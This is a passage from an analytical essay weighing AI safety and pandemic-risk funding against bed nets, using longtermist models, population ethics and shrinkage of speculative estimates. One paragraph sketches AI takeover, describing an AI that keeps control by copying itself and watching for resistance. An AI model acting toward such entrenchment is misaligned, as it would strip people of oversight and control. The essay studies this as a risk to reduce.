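The weakest part of the estimate is the 0.1-point cut in risk. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds like ours and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That seems plausible, but it is a guess. With their cautious inputs, the package costs more than it is worth if the true cut is below about 0.06 points. The result also depends on the value placed on a life. At $100,000 per healthy year, a more common standard for medical spending, the benefit is $412 billion, which only just covers the cost. At $50,000, the package as a whole would not be worth its cost, although they believe that many of its parts would be.

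Another problem is that the measures are bundled. A few excellent, cheap measures can make a package worth its total cost even if some of the expensive ones aren't worth funding. Of the roughly $320 billion in itemised costs, about 94% is for biosecurity, including $122 billion for a national network to detect new pathogens in wastewater. AI safety and governance receive $10 billion, although AI accounts for more than half of the risk.

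For pandemics, though, Shulman and Thornley make an argument that doesn't depend on forecasting unprecedented disasters. COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion by one estimate, and pandemics that bad seem to occur about once a century. Cutting the annual chance of one from 1% to 0.8% is therefore worth $32 billion a year, more than their pandemic measures would cost.

The case for government action is good, but it doesn't show that catastrophe work is more cost-effective than global health. If we count everyone in the world, a 0.1-point cut in risk saves an expected 5 million lives at $80,000 each, about nineteen times the cost of saving a life with nets. Even the 0.5-point cut costs $16,000 per life. To match nets, the package would have to cut the risk by about 1.86 points, the entire risk that Shulman and Thornley estimate for the decade.

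Its AI component might be much more cost-effective. If the $10 billion for AI produced half of the 0.1-point cut, it would save a life for $4,000, about as cheaply as nets. Advocacy could be even cheaper for a donor. If spending $100 million on it made Congress one percentage point more likely to adopt the package, the donor would pay $2,000 per expected life saved.

Shulman and Thornley expect returns to fall quickly once governments have funded the best measures, partly because the measures overlap. In their example, there is a 10% chance of a large outbreak of an engineered pathogen and a 10% chance that such an outbreak ends in existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Halving either chance cuts the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, but then halving the other cuts it by only another 0.25 points.

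Leaving out future generations also changes which catastrophe grants look best. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective?* explains that if only the present generation counts, the step from peace to the first war (8.1 billion deaths at today's population) is far worse than the step from the first war to the second (another 82 million). On this view, refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation are therefore poor value, while preventing a war or pandemic that most people would survive can be good value. Shulman and Thornley still think governments should build refuges if citizens want to pay for them. If each American paid $5 a year, the budget would be $1.65 billion a year.

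### Slowing AI down

Reducing AI risk by delaying AI has a cost for people alive today, because they might die before it can help them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out how large that cost could be. He considers an AI advanced enough to cure ageing, so that everyone's death rate falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years, compared with 40 remaining years for the average person now. If launching the AI has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy whenever:

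(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If the AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would fall to 33%.

Most of the 1,400 years lie centuries away, so discounting them makes a great difference. Suppose the annual death rate is 1/40 before the launch and 1/1,400 after it, and people discount future years at a rate d. Remaining life is then worth 1 ÷ (death rate + d), and the highest acceptable risk is:

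1 − (1/1,400 + d) ÷ (1/40 + d)

At a discount rate of 3%, which Bostrom treats as a medium value, the limit falls from 97% to 44%. Doubling the quality of life after the launch would raise it to 72%.

Waiting is usually better than launching now or never launching, because safety work may lower the risk. In most of Bostrom's models, the best delay is no more than a few years. It is longest when safety improves at a fairly slow but steady rate, because a long wait is unnecessary if progress is fast and pointless if it is very slow. He favours developing the technology quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers can then test the finished system.

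Bostrom's models probably exaggerate the harm of a short pause. A year's delay is roughly worth it if it raises the chance of a safe launch by a larger proportion than the share of people who die while waiting. At the models' death rate of 1 in 40 a year, or 2.5%, the delay has to cut a 20% risk of an unsafe launch to 18%. But Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day amounts to only about 0.76% of the world's population a year, and at that rate a cut to 19.4% is enough. The higher death rate suits long delays better, because today's young people would have grown old by the end of them.

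Bostrom also lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as driving development underground or into military programmes. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered, but regards it as one component of a more plausible view. Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper's accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that the race to build superintelligence will kill him before he is 65, so concern for people already alive can also be a reason to oppose the race.

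According to *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent, but selfish AI developers who value their own survival should accept even more risk. Better safety techniques might then lead them to deploy sooner, which would cancel some of the benefit.

For a donor with a person-affecting view, research that makes AI safer without delaying it is therefore more attractive than a campaign for a long moratorium. Much longer lives would also change the comparison with nets. If every survivor gains centuries, a child no longer has much more to lose than an adult, and the break-even point falls from 0.37 basis points towards the 0.28 obtained by counting lives.

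### Health benefits in a world that may not last

Saving a child from malaria does less good if a catastrophe kills the child ten years later. If the annual chance of catastrophe is h, the chance of reaching year t without one is e^(−ht). Averaging this over T years gives the share of a health benefit that survives:

(1 − e^(−hT)) ÷ (hT)

With a 1% annual chance of catastrophe and 60 years of benefit, about 75% of the benefit remains, which raises the cost of a healthy year from $82 to $109. That is a pessimistic case, because it implies a 45% chance of catastrophe within the 60 years. The share that remains is 95% at Shulman and Thornley's 1.85% per decade, but only 46% at 3% a year.

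The discount for future catastrophes barely changes the ranking, because it also applies to people saved from one catastrophe, who can die in the next. Over the 40 years that the average person has left, a 1% annual chance of catastrophe leaves 82% of the benefit. When both are discounted, nets lose only about 9% relative to catastrophe work. A donor who discounts health benefits for this reason but not the benefits of risk reduction is making a mistake.

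AI could also change the world without destroying it. *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* argues that GiveWell should account for the possibility of transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution. As a first approximation, it converts two sets of forecasts into annual chances of TAI arriving of 1.9% and 3.8%, but it notes that a proper model would let the chance vary from year to year.

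Such a change would matter most for future income. Suppose a child who avoids malaria earns more for 40 years, starting 15 years from now, and the extra income is worth nothing once AI has made everyone rich. About 53% of the income benefit would remain if the chance of such a change were 1.9% a year, and 29% if it were 3.8%. Higher income is 30% of the modelled benefit of the Nigerian nets, so the total benefit would fall by roughly 14% or 21%. Some of this reduction overlaps with GiveWell's existing allowance for fundamental changes.

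The benefit of survival could instead grow if AI extends lifespans. If a child saved by a bednet has even a 5% chance of living an extra 1,000 years thanks to AI, that adds 50 expected years and almost doubles the benefit. The same chance would also make preventing a catastrophe more valuable, so it is a reason to save lives soon by either route and doesn't favour one over the other.

### Giving now or later

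Cheaper medicine would make future health donations less useful. If AI produces a far better malaria vaccine in 2036, money held until then will save fewer lives than money spent on nets today. *Do short AI timelines demand short giving timelines?* (2025) argues for giving soon because the donor won't be alive to help anyone in 2040 if superintelligence goes horribly, and people will need little help if it goes wonderfully. One reply is that the outcome could lie in between. AI might replace most human labour and leave people without capital much worse off, in which case savings would be very useful.

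A simple rule is to delay giving only if the annual return on investments is higher than the annual chance that the money becomes useless plus the annual rise in the cost of doing good. With a 7% return, a 4% annual chance of a transformation that makes donations useless, and costs that rise by 3% a year, giving now and waiting are equally good. If the return were slightly lower, giving now would be better.

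Recent experience suggests that costs could rise much faster than 3%. The fall in GiveWell's bar implies that saving a life at the margin became about a third more expensive in six months. *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are* anticipates a large increase in donations after Anthropic sells shares to the public, plausibly enough to double funding for global health even if most of the money goes to AI safety. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell USD1 billion* argues that AI wealth and short timelines already determine the budgets for bed nets. A donor who delays giving to global health may have to compete with much larger funders for the remaining opportunities.

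Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* is more favourable to waiting. It suggests that AI could bring large investment returns and new giving opportunities, and that donors who maximise expected value should consider saving a decent proportion of their portfolio. Its rough rule is to give at least 2–8% over the whole period before transformative AI, and to give more as time passes if the technology doesn't arrive. But investments can crash, governments can seize extraordinary profits and donors can lose their motivation.

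Rethink Priorities makes an exception for donors concerned about AI safety and says they should give more now. A grant to make the first superintelligent systems safe has to arrive before someone builds them, whereas a bed net will still protect a child in 2035 if malaria remains common.

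## The ranking when future generations count

If the absence of future people is a loss, human extinction is a far greater loss than the deaths of today's eight billion people. In the opening example, adding 10,000 years of future generations put the risk programme far ahead of the health programme. Many longtermists think 10,000 years is much too short.

### The longtermist argument

Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), starts with a future in which people never leave Earth. The planet should stay habitable for another billion years, and if a billion people can live on it at any one time, at least 10^16 lives of normal length are still to come. Cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives. If humanity's descendants spread through space as digital minds, he estimates 10^52 lives or more.

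Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, compare this kind of work directly with bed nets. Strong longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter most in today's most important decisions. In its simplest form, their argument has four premises:

1. The expected number of future people is enormous, counting any digital minds with the same moral status.
2. A good life adds the same value whenever it takes place, and creating one is a gain.
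3. People today can change the chance that the world settles into a good or bad state that lasts.
4. The best option is the one with the highest expected value.

Estimates of the number of future people differ by dozens of orders of magnitude. If humanity lasts about a million years, like a typical mammal species, and each century contains 10 billion lives, 100 trillion people (10^14) are still to come. A civilisation that filled the Milky Way could contain 10^36 lives, or 10^45 with digital minds. The largest scenarios dominate any average, since even a 0.01% credence in the 10^36 scenario adds 10^32 expected lives. Greaves and MacAskill use 10^24 as their main estimate and also try 10^18 and 10^14. The lowest estimate assumes no chance of space settlement or digital minds.

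The table shows their estimates of the lives saved or added by spending $100.

| Use of $100 | 10^24 future lives | 10^18 | 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed nets, near-term effects only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Detecting the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preventing pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making AI safer | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

They assume that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is 0.1% and that $1 billion would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. Spending $1 billion would therefore reduce the risk by 0.1 basis points, slightly less than in Duffy's low scenario. Yet even in the last column, AI safety does 4,000 times as much good as nets.

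The argument depends on counting future lives in full. If people discounted future welfare by 1% a year simply because it is in the future, an endless future at today's population would be worth only 100 years of present life. Greaves and MacAskill accept that even a modest discount of this kind would defeat their argument, but almost all moral philosophers reject discounting welfare for time alone.

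### What constant risk does to the future

Preventing extinction this century doesn't guarantee a million more years, because humanity could die out in the next one. Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, works out how much this matters, using a simple model from Ord. Every century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. A century counts only if humanity survives it. The expected value of the future is therefore:

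v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries.

Suppose a donor cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Survivors get this century, worth v, plus a future worth v(1 − r) ÷ r, which add up to v ÷ r. The gain is:

f × r × (v ÷ r) = f × v

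The risk r cancels out because a higher risk means there is more danger to remove but proportionally shortens the future that the donor saves. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%. Cutting it from 20% to 19% is a 5% reduction, so it gains 0.05 centuries, or five years of human life at its present scale.

Longer-lasting reductions help less than one might expect. Cutting the risk in *every* future century by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, gains only five-ninths of a century. In this model, it is hard to combine two beliefs that many people who work on existential risk hold: that the risk is very high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable.

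Risk reduction is still more cost-effective than bed nets under Thorstad's result. A century at today's population contains 820 billion years of life, so surviving this one is worth 4.1 trillion years if the risk stays at 20%. In Duffy's middle scenario, $1 billion removes 1.6 basis points of risk, which gains 656 million years at about $1.50 each. Nets in Nigeria cost $82 per healthy year. Even in her low scenario, risk reduction costs $16 per year, making it five times as cost-effective as nets.

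A lead of five or fifty times no longer leaves an enormous margin for error, so a donor again has to care whether the estimate of basis points is right. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's pandemic programme shows how easily the ranking can change. On their highest estimate of the risk, it removes 0.008 basis points per $1 billion, at a cost of about $305 per year of life, nearly four times that of nets.

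### If the danger passes

The time of perils hypothesis can restore the astronomical value. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one. Surviving this century is then worth 1,000 centuries, compared with five if the risk stayed at 20%. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 19% gains 10 centuries instead of 0.05.

The fall has to come soon and be very steep. The table shows the gain, in centuries, from the same one-point cut under Thorstad's formula.

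| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 8 | 4 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 80 | 41 | 13 | 1.5 |

If the danger lasts 20 centuries, humanity has only about a 1% chance of surviving it, so preventing one catastrophe will probably just leave people to die in a later one.

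The hypothesis can affect whether the pandemic programme ranks above nets. If the risk falls to 0.1% after this century, the cost drops from $305 to about $1.50 per year of life, making the programme far more cost-effective than nets. But with Millett and Snyder-Beattie's much lower estimate for terrorism, the programme still costs about $220 per year of life.

### Should anyone expect such a fall?

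Bostrom argues that a technologically mature civilisation would be safe because it would have few dangerous technologies left to discover, it could ask superintelligent advisers to foresee threats, and its colonies in space could survive a disaster on any one planet. But it would be hard to reach that stage quickly. People who think today's risk is high usually blame new technology, and technology will keep advancing.

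The astronomer Carl Sagan hoped that humanity's wisdom would catch up with its power, and Ord has developed the idea by describing virtues, such as patience and unity, that humanity as a whole could acquire. Thorstad replies that neither of them explains how this would reduce risk so much. If humanity united into one decision-maker, existential risk would matter at most about twenty times as much to it as it had to a country with 5% of the world's people. Even if risk fell in the same proportion, it would only go from 20% to 1%.

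A better argument comes from an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner (2020). As people become richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should move workers and research into safety. Under some conditions, this pushes existential risk towards zero, although it may rise for centuries first. Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for the hypothesis but doubts that the model fits the main dangers, because it treats consumption as the source of risk. That is reasonable for climate change but less so for AI and engineered pathogens. Safety research can also create new risks, since a technology that deflects asteroids away from Earth could steer one towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, but each country would rather leave the expense to others.

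Settling other planets would mainly protect people from natural disasters. Ord puts the existential risk from natural causes at one in 10,000 per century, and the risk from all causes at one in six this century. A hostile AI or an engineered pathogen could also reach people on Mars. Colonies many light years apart would be safer, but humanity is unlikely to have them for millennia.

Advanced AI could end the time of perils, for example by putting one institution in control of all the other dangers. Thorstad leaves out this argument, which matters a great deal to AI safety donors. The danger from building the first superintelligent systems might also occur only once. But AI accounts for about 60% of existential risk in Ord's estimate. If that share disappeared after this century and nothing else changed, a 20% risk per century would fall to 8%, and the one-point cut would gain 0.125 centuries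 instead of 0.05. For the gain to approach 10 centuries, AI would also have to greatly reduce the risks from pathogens, wars and future inventions by people or machines.

A future fall in risk matters even to a donor who isn't confident it will happen. If the donor gives a 10% chance to risk falling to 0.1% after this century and a 90% chance to it staying at 20%, the expected gain from the one-point cut is 1.05 centuries. That is about a tenth of the gain if the fall were certain, but 21 times the gain if risk were sure to stay constant.

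Critics of Thorstad use a similar argument. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give a very high or very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years. Thorstad (2024), in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that leading estimates of the value of reducing risk are much too high, including Bostrom's, which is based on a billion-year future. He objects that the tiny risk reduction in Bostrom's calculation has to apply to the whole period, not just to this century. Even a 1% chance of surviving that long requires an average risk below one in two million per century. That is a good reason to give survival a low probability, but it doesn't by itself justify a probability of almost zero.

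The critics also say that a constant risk might be much lower than Thorstad assumes. The economist Nicholas Stern used 0.1% a year, but another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thinks that is at least ten times too high. Those rates imply expected futures of 1,000 years and at least 10,000 years, so someone who finds both equally credible should expect at least 5,500 years. That corresponds to a constant risk of at most about 0.018% a year, much closer to Ng's rate than to Stern's. A lower constant risk makes it more valuable to remove a fixed number of basis points, but not to remove a fixed *share* of the risk, because that gain is still f × v.

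### Growth and effects that wash out

The calculations so far assume that every century has the same value. At a constant 20% risk, the one-point cut gains 0.25 centuries if value grows in proportion to time, so that the tenth century is worth ten times the first. It gains 2.25 centuries if value grows with the square of time and about 30 if it grows with the cube. Cubic growth can therefore make risk reduction more valuable than the time of perils does, even though risk stays at 20% in later centuries.

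People could produce cubic growth by settling space in all directions at a fixed speed, because the volume they reached would grow with the cube of time. Thorstad is sceptical that this will happen, because demographers expect the world's population to shrink eventually and settlers would have to keep expanding aggressively for many centuries. They would also have to start soon, because at a risk of 20% a century, humanity has only an 11% chance of surviving the next ten centuries.

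*Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk* (Clatterbuck, 2024) describes a model that Arvo Muñoz Morán built at Rethink Priorities to combine such assumptions. He paired five paths for the growth of value with several paths for risk, including constant risk, a single time of perils, and repeated dangerous periods separated by safer ones. In the model, a future with a time of perils followed by cubic growth was 110 million times as valuable as one with constant risk and constant value. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* concludes that the value of reducing risk is astronomical only under a few assumptions.

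The gap is so large that a one-in-a-million credence in the best scenario still adds 110 times the value of the baseline. A donor who maximises expected value would mostly be betting on that scenario. Whether that is reasonable depends on one's view of fanaticism.

In the model, a project's value also depends on how long it keeps risk down. A law that Congress repeals after five years is worth much less than one that lowers risk for a century, though each extra year of protection adds less than the one before. This counts against many policy grants, because a new government could reverse their effects.

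Greaves and MacAskill discuss a more general version of this worry, which they call the washing-out hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the expected effects of almost any action fade so quickly that the near future matters most. They accept this for many decisions but not for those that affect the chance of human extinction, because humanity, once extinct, is very unlikely to evolve again.

The philosopher Christian Tarsney allows for even that kind of effect to fade. In his model, some event has a constant chance q each year of cancelling the difference a donor made. For example, a second catastrophe might destroy the civilisation the donor saved, or a new civilisation might have arisen anyway after the first catastrophe. The chance that the difference still exists after t years is e^(−qt). If the difference is worth the same amount every year it lasts, its expected total is 1 ÷ q years of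 value, which is 100 years when q is 1% and 10,000 years when q is 0.01%. If its value instead grows with the cube of time from the start, the expected total is proportional to 1 ÷ q⁴, so a tenfold fall in q makes the project 10,000 times as valuable.

Tarsney concluded that longtermist projects generally have higher expected value than the alternatives, but that on some plausible views of the world this is only because of tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs.

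### Which lives add value

All these estimates use the *total view*, on which an outcome's value is the sum of everyone's welfare, so each happy person who comes to exist adds their full lifetime welfare. Other views in population ethics, not only person-affecting ones, value the same future differently.

*Critical-level views* subtract a fixed amount, the critical level, from the welfare of every life, so creating a person is good only if their welfare exceeds that level. If the average future life has 10 units of welfare and the critical level is 9, each new life adds only 1 unit, and the future loses 90% of its value. Saving a child from malaria still counts in full, because the child already exists and the subtraction applies whether or not they are saved. In Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate, $100 spent on AI safety would then be worth 10 lives instead of 100, which is still 400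 times as good as spending it on bed nets.

The critical level would have to reach 9.9975 to make nets and extinction risk reduction equal. Above 10, the extra lives would make the world worse, and preventing extinction would be bad apart from its effects on people already alive. A critical-level view therefore usually either ranks extinction risk reduction far ahead of nets or counts survival as a harm.

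*Asymmetric views* give more weight to bad lives than to good ones. On the strongest version, creating a miserable person is bad but creating a happy person is neutral. If one in a hundred of the next 100 trillion people would be miserable, humanity's survival would add a trillion bad lives, with only the interests of people alive today to offset them. On a milder version, happy lives add value but one miserable life cancels out 50 of them. The future would then keep about half its value, though it would be worth nothing if one miserable life cancelled out 99 happy ones.

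The case for AI safety depends less on these views than the case for pandemic prevention does. Greaves and MacAskill describe futures in which a superintelligent AI takes over, or a dictator uses one to rule indefinitely, and a huge population exists either way. Making those lives better is good on total, critical-level and most asymmetric views. Clatterbuck also warns that extinction may not be the worst outcome, since humanity could survive for a very long time under an AI dictatorship or mistreat vast numbers of digital minds. Preventing a pandemic does not make such futures less likely.

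MacAskill argued in 2025 that improving the future may matter more than reducing the risk of extinction, even on views that place great value on survival. The expected value of the future is the chance that humanity survives multiplied by how good the future is if it does. Suppose the chance of survival is 90% and the surviving civilisation achieves 20% of what it could, so the expected value is 18% of the maximum. Removing all extinction risk would raise this to 20%, while doubling the quality of the surviving future would raise it to 36%. Improving that quality from 20% to just over 22% would do as much good as removing all extinction risk.

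This shows how much there is to gain but not what it costs. Funders have at least a rough idea of how to make extinction less likely, but people disagree about what a good future is, and the effects of a campaign to improve values in 2026 could easily disappear by 2100. MacAskill's argument is most persuasive for decisions that may soon become permanent, such as who controls the first superintelligent systems and what goals their developers give them.

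### Why pandemics fall behind AI

Counting future generations reverses the result of Parfit's comparison of two wars. The step from a war that kills 99% of people to one that kills everyone also prevents all future lives. If 100 trillion people would otherwise live in the future, and the survivors of the smaller war would rebuild, that step is about 12,000 times as bad as the step from peace to the smaller war.

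Bostrom thinks that humanity would eventually recover even from the complete collapse of civilisation, and that anyone who predicts a permanent collapse has to explain why humanity wouldn't recover. His earlier paper, *Existential Risks*, calls disasters "endurable" if humanity could recover from them, however horrible they are. On this view, most pandemics are endurable, and even one that killed a billion people might leave the far future almost unchanged.

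By contrast, an AI that took control could keep it, because it could copy itself, watch for resistance and outlive any human ruler. Suppose a devastating plague and an AI takeover are equally likely this century, but only one plague in a hundred causes a permanent loss, while every takeover does. AI takeover then accounts for a hundred times as much expected long-term loss as plague. If half of all takeovers were reversible, it would still account for fifty times as much. An AI takeover might also be less bad than extinction if the AIs had good lives, or worse if they had terrible ones.

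Severe pandemics remain important, though, because they carry a small chance of permanent harm. If 100 trillion future lives are at stake, a plague that kills 99% of people needs only a one in 12,000 chance of preventing recovery for the expected loss of future lives to matter as much as the deaths. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney) calls 10^16 future lives a typical lower-end estimate. With that many at stake, a chance of about one in 1.2 million is enough.

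Counting future generations also changes which pandemic grants are the best value. Refuges where a few survivors could rebuild may be among the best options, though they were poor value when only people alive today counted. Protective equipment and defences against engineered pathogens become more attractive relative to preventing ordinary outbreaks.

In Greaves and MacAskill's table, AI risk reduction is 5,000 times as cost-effective as pandemic prevention, but most of that gap comes from the programmes they chose. They assume that the risk from AI is about 22 times the risk of a pandemic that causes extinction. They also assume that removing 1% of the risk costs $1 billion for AI and $250 billion for pandemics, which accounts for the other factor of 250. The pandemic figure is for improving health systems in general, while the AI figure is for carefully selected projects. If an equally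 well-chosen pandemic programme could remove 1% of the risk for $1 billion, AI risk reduction would be only about 22 times as cost-effective.

### Could health spending compete in the long run?

The comparison so far counts the long-run effects of risk reduction but only the near-term effects of nets. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge this. They allow that nets could be the best way to improve the far future, but it would be a suspicious coincidence if a programme chosen for its near-term benefits also had the greatest long-term benefits.

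Even small long-run effects can matter. Bostrom thinks saving a billion lives would almost certainly do more good or harm through its effect on existential risk than through the lives themselves. With 10^16 lives at stake, changing that risk by a thousandth of a basis point would affect as many lives in expectation. But he doesn't say whether the change would be good or bad. Healthier and richer countries might spend more on safety, as Aschenbrenner's model implies, or they might develop dangerous technologies sooner.

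Faster economic growth is unlikely to close the gap. Bostrom regards even a delay of several million years as brief compared with the time available to a civilisation that spreads through space. In a future of just one million years, Duffy's low scenario of 0.15 basis points is worth 15 years of that future. To match it through growth, $1 billion of nets would have to bring all later progress forward by at least 15 years, which isn't plausible when world output is more than $100 trillion a year.

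Nets compare better with AI safety if saving lives also increases the future population. Spending $1 billion on nets would save 233,000 people, or 0.0028% of everyone alive. If saving them made every later generation larger by the same proportion, it would add as much to the future as removing 0.28 basis points of extinction risk, the break-even point from the previous section. Nets would then be more cost-effective than AI safety on Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions and in Duffy's low scenario, but less cost-effective in her middle scenario.

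But the extra population would probably not last. Parents may have fewer children if more of them survive, and the size of future generations also depends on land, energy and how many children people want. If the increase halved with each generation, the total gain would be only twice the number of people first saved. For nets to compete by increasing the population, saving a child in 2026 would have to make the population larger for as long as humanity exists.

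## How far to trust speculative estimates

In Duffy's middle scenario, where existential risk stays at 20% per century, saving a year of life through risk reduction costs about $1.50. Providing a healthy year through bed nets in Nigeria costs $82, so at face value risk reduction is about 55 times as cost-effective. But the two estimates could be wrong by very different amounts, because the $82 comes largely from randomised trials and known prices, while the $1.50 depends on one researcher's judgement of how much $1 billion would reduce the risk.

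### Shrinking an estimate towards a prior

GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) that a very rough estimate should barely change a donor's mind, even if it is as likely to be too low as too high. The donor should start from a prior, meaning what they would expect of such a programme before seeing the estimate. The rougher the estimate, the closer they should stay to the prior.

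He took an example from BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers by users' reviews. The site in effect gave every beer ten extra reviews at the average score of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews would score 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars would score 4.70.

Charities don't come with a count of reviews, so Karnofsky weighted the prior and the estimate by their precision, which is one divided by the variance. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics:

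adjusted estimate = (prior ÷ prior variance + estimate ÷ error variance) ÷ (1 ÷ prior variance + 1 ÷ error variance)

Cost-effectiveness varies by large factors between programmes, so the formula is easier to apply to its logarithm. On this scale, 0 means as cost-effective as a good health programme, 1 means ten times as cost-effective and 3 means a thousand times. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a programme has about a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of ten of the health benchmark.

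An analyst then estimates that an AI programme is 1,000 times as good as the benchmark, with a standard deviation of 2 orders of magnitude, so an error of a hundredfold in either direction would be unremarkable. Uncertainty this wide is plausible, given that Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimates of extinction risk from engineered pandemics differ by a factor of 12,500. The adjusted estimate is (3 ÷ 4) ÷ (1 + 1 ÷ 4), or 0.6 on the log scale, which is about 4 times the benchmark. If the standard deviation were 0.5, the adjusted estimate would be 2.4, or about 250 times the benchmark.

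The same claimed multiple of 1,000 therefore shrinks to 4 or to 250, depending on how rough the estimate is. A flat discount, such as the tenfold cut for weak evidence in the opening example, makes the same cut in both cases. Karnofsky objected to such discounts because their size isn't tied to the weakness of the estimate or its distance from the prior.

But 4 and 250 are medians, and a donor who maximises expected value needs the mean. Guy Srinivasan, a reader of Karnofsky's post, noticed that the original mathematics conflated the two. On this scale, the mean is the median multiplied by e^(2.65 × variance). The adjusted variance in the first case is 0.8, so the mean is about 33 times the benchmark. Half of that mean comes from the 2% chance that the programme is more than about 280 times as good as health. If the donor caps the programme's value at 100 times the benchmark, the mean falls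 to 16.

Much of the 33 comes from the prior rather than the analyst's estimate. The prior has a median of 1 but a mean of 14, because it allows for a few exceptionally cost-effective programmes. A donor who holds it would rank even an unexamined programme above health on expected value. The table shows how much the prior matters by holding the estimate at 1,000 times the benchmark in every row.

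| Prior median, relative to health | Standard deviation of prior | Standard deviation of error | Adjusted median | Adjusted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 250 | 430 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 33 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

A prior median of 1 assumes that the typical speculative programme is as good as nets. This is generous, because GiveWell chose its top charities after a long search and most programmes do much less good. If the typical speculative programme is a hundredth as good as nets, nets rank first even when programmes are compared by their means.

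Nobody knows how widely programmes vary in cost-effectiveness, either. David Barry, another reader, supposed that a charity estimated to save a life for $100 was in the top 5% of those treating the same disease. The typical charity would then save a life for about $4,500 if the cost per life saved spanned four orders of magnitude across the middle 95% of these charities, but for $260 if it spanned only one.

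With the prior in the second row and an error of 2, the 55-fold lead from Duffy's scenario shrinks to a median of about 2 and a mean of about 19.

Karnofsky's own examples used an ordinary scale, which discounts large claims much more heavily. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a claim of size X has an error as large as X, the adjusted value is X ÷ (X² + 1). A claim of 10 is then adjusted to about 0.1 and a claim of 100 to about 0.01, so the larger claim counts for less. Toby Ord agreed that donors should adjust towards a prior, but replied that neither this distribution nor the logarithmic one suits claims about tiny chances of enormous effects.

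### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Donors also choose which estimates to act on, and that choice can introduce bias. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if each estimate on its own is unbiased. An option can rank first because it is good or because its estimate is too high, and the top estimate is usually at least a little too high.

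Suppose three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be 0.85 on average, so anyone who picks that option will overestimate its value by 0.85 on average. With 30 options, the average overestimate is about two standard deviations, according to Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

The problem is smaller when the options really differ in value. If their true values are one standard deviation apart, the best option has the highest estimate 73% of the time. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the expected disappointment in this case from 0.22 to 0.54 after a reader pointed out an error.

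The optimiser's curse is worst where errors are widest. Suppose a health programme and an AI programme are equally good, and their estimates have independent errors with standard deviations of 0.1 and 2 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. Each programme will have the higher estimate half the time. When the health programme does, its estimate is almost exactly right on average, but when the AI programme does, its estimate is typically about forty times too high.

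If a funder compares ten such AI programmes, none of them actually better than health, the one with the highest estimate will typically seem about 1,200 times as good. The funder should therefore expect to find a claim of roughly 1,000 times even when no AI programme is better than health.

Smith and Winkler recommend shrinking the estimates towards a prior. If the prior and the assumed size of the error are right, this fully corrects for the optimizer's curse, and a donor who then discounts an estimate again because it ranked first is correcting the same problem twice.

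*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd et al., 2026) tests a version of this remedy at Meta and reports that it reduced bias more than existing methods, even when some of its assumptions were badly wrong. A company that runs many experiments can learn how far first estimates usually fall, but AI safety funders have no comparable record because nobody has measured the true effect of any grant on extinction risk.

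Many cost-effectiveness estimates for AI grants also share an input, such as the probability of catastrophe. If that number is too high, all of those grants look better than they are, and comparing them with each other won't reveal the mistake.

### How error grows with time

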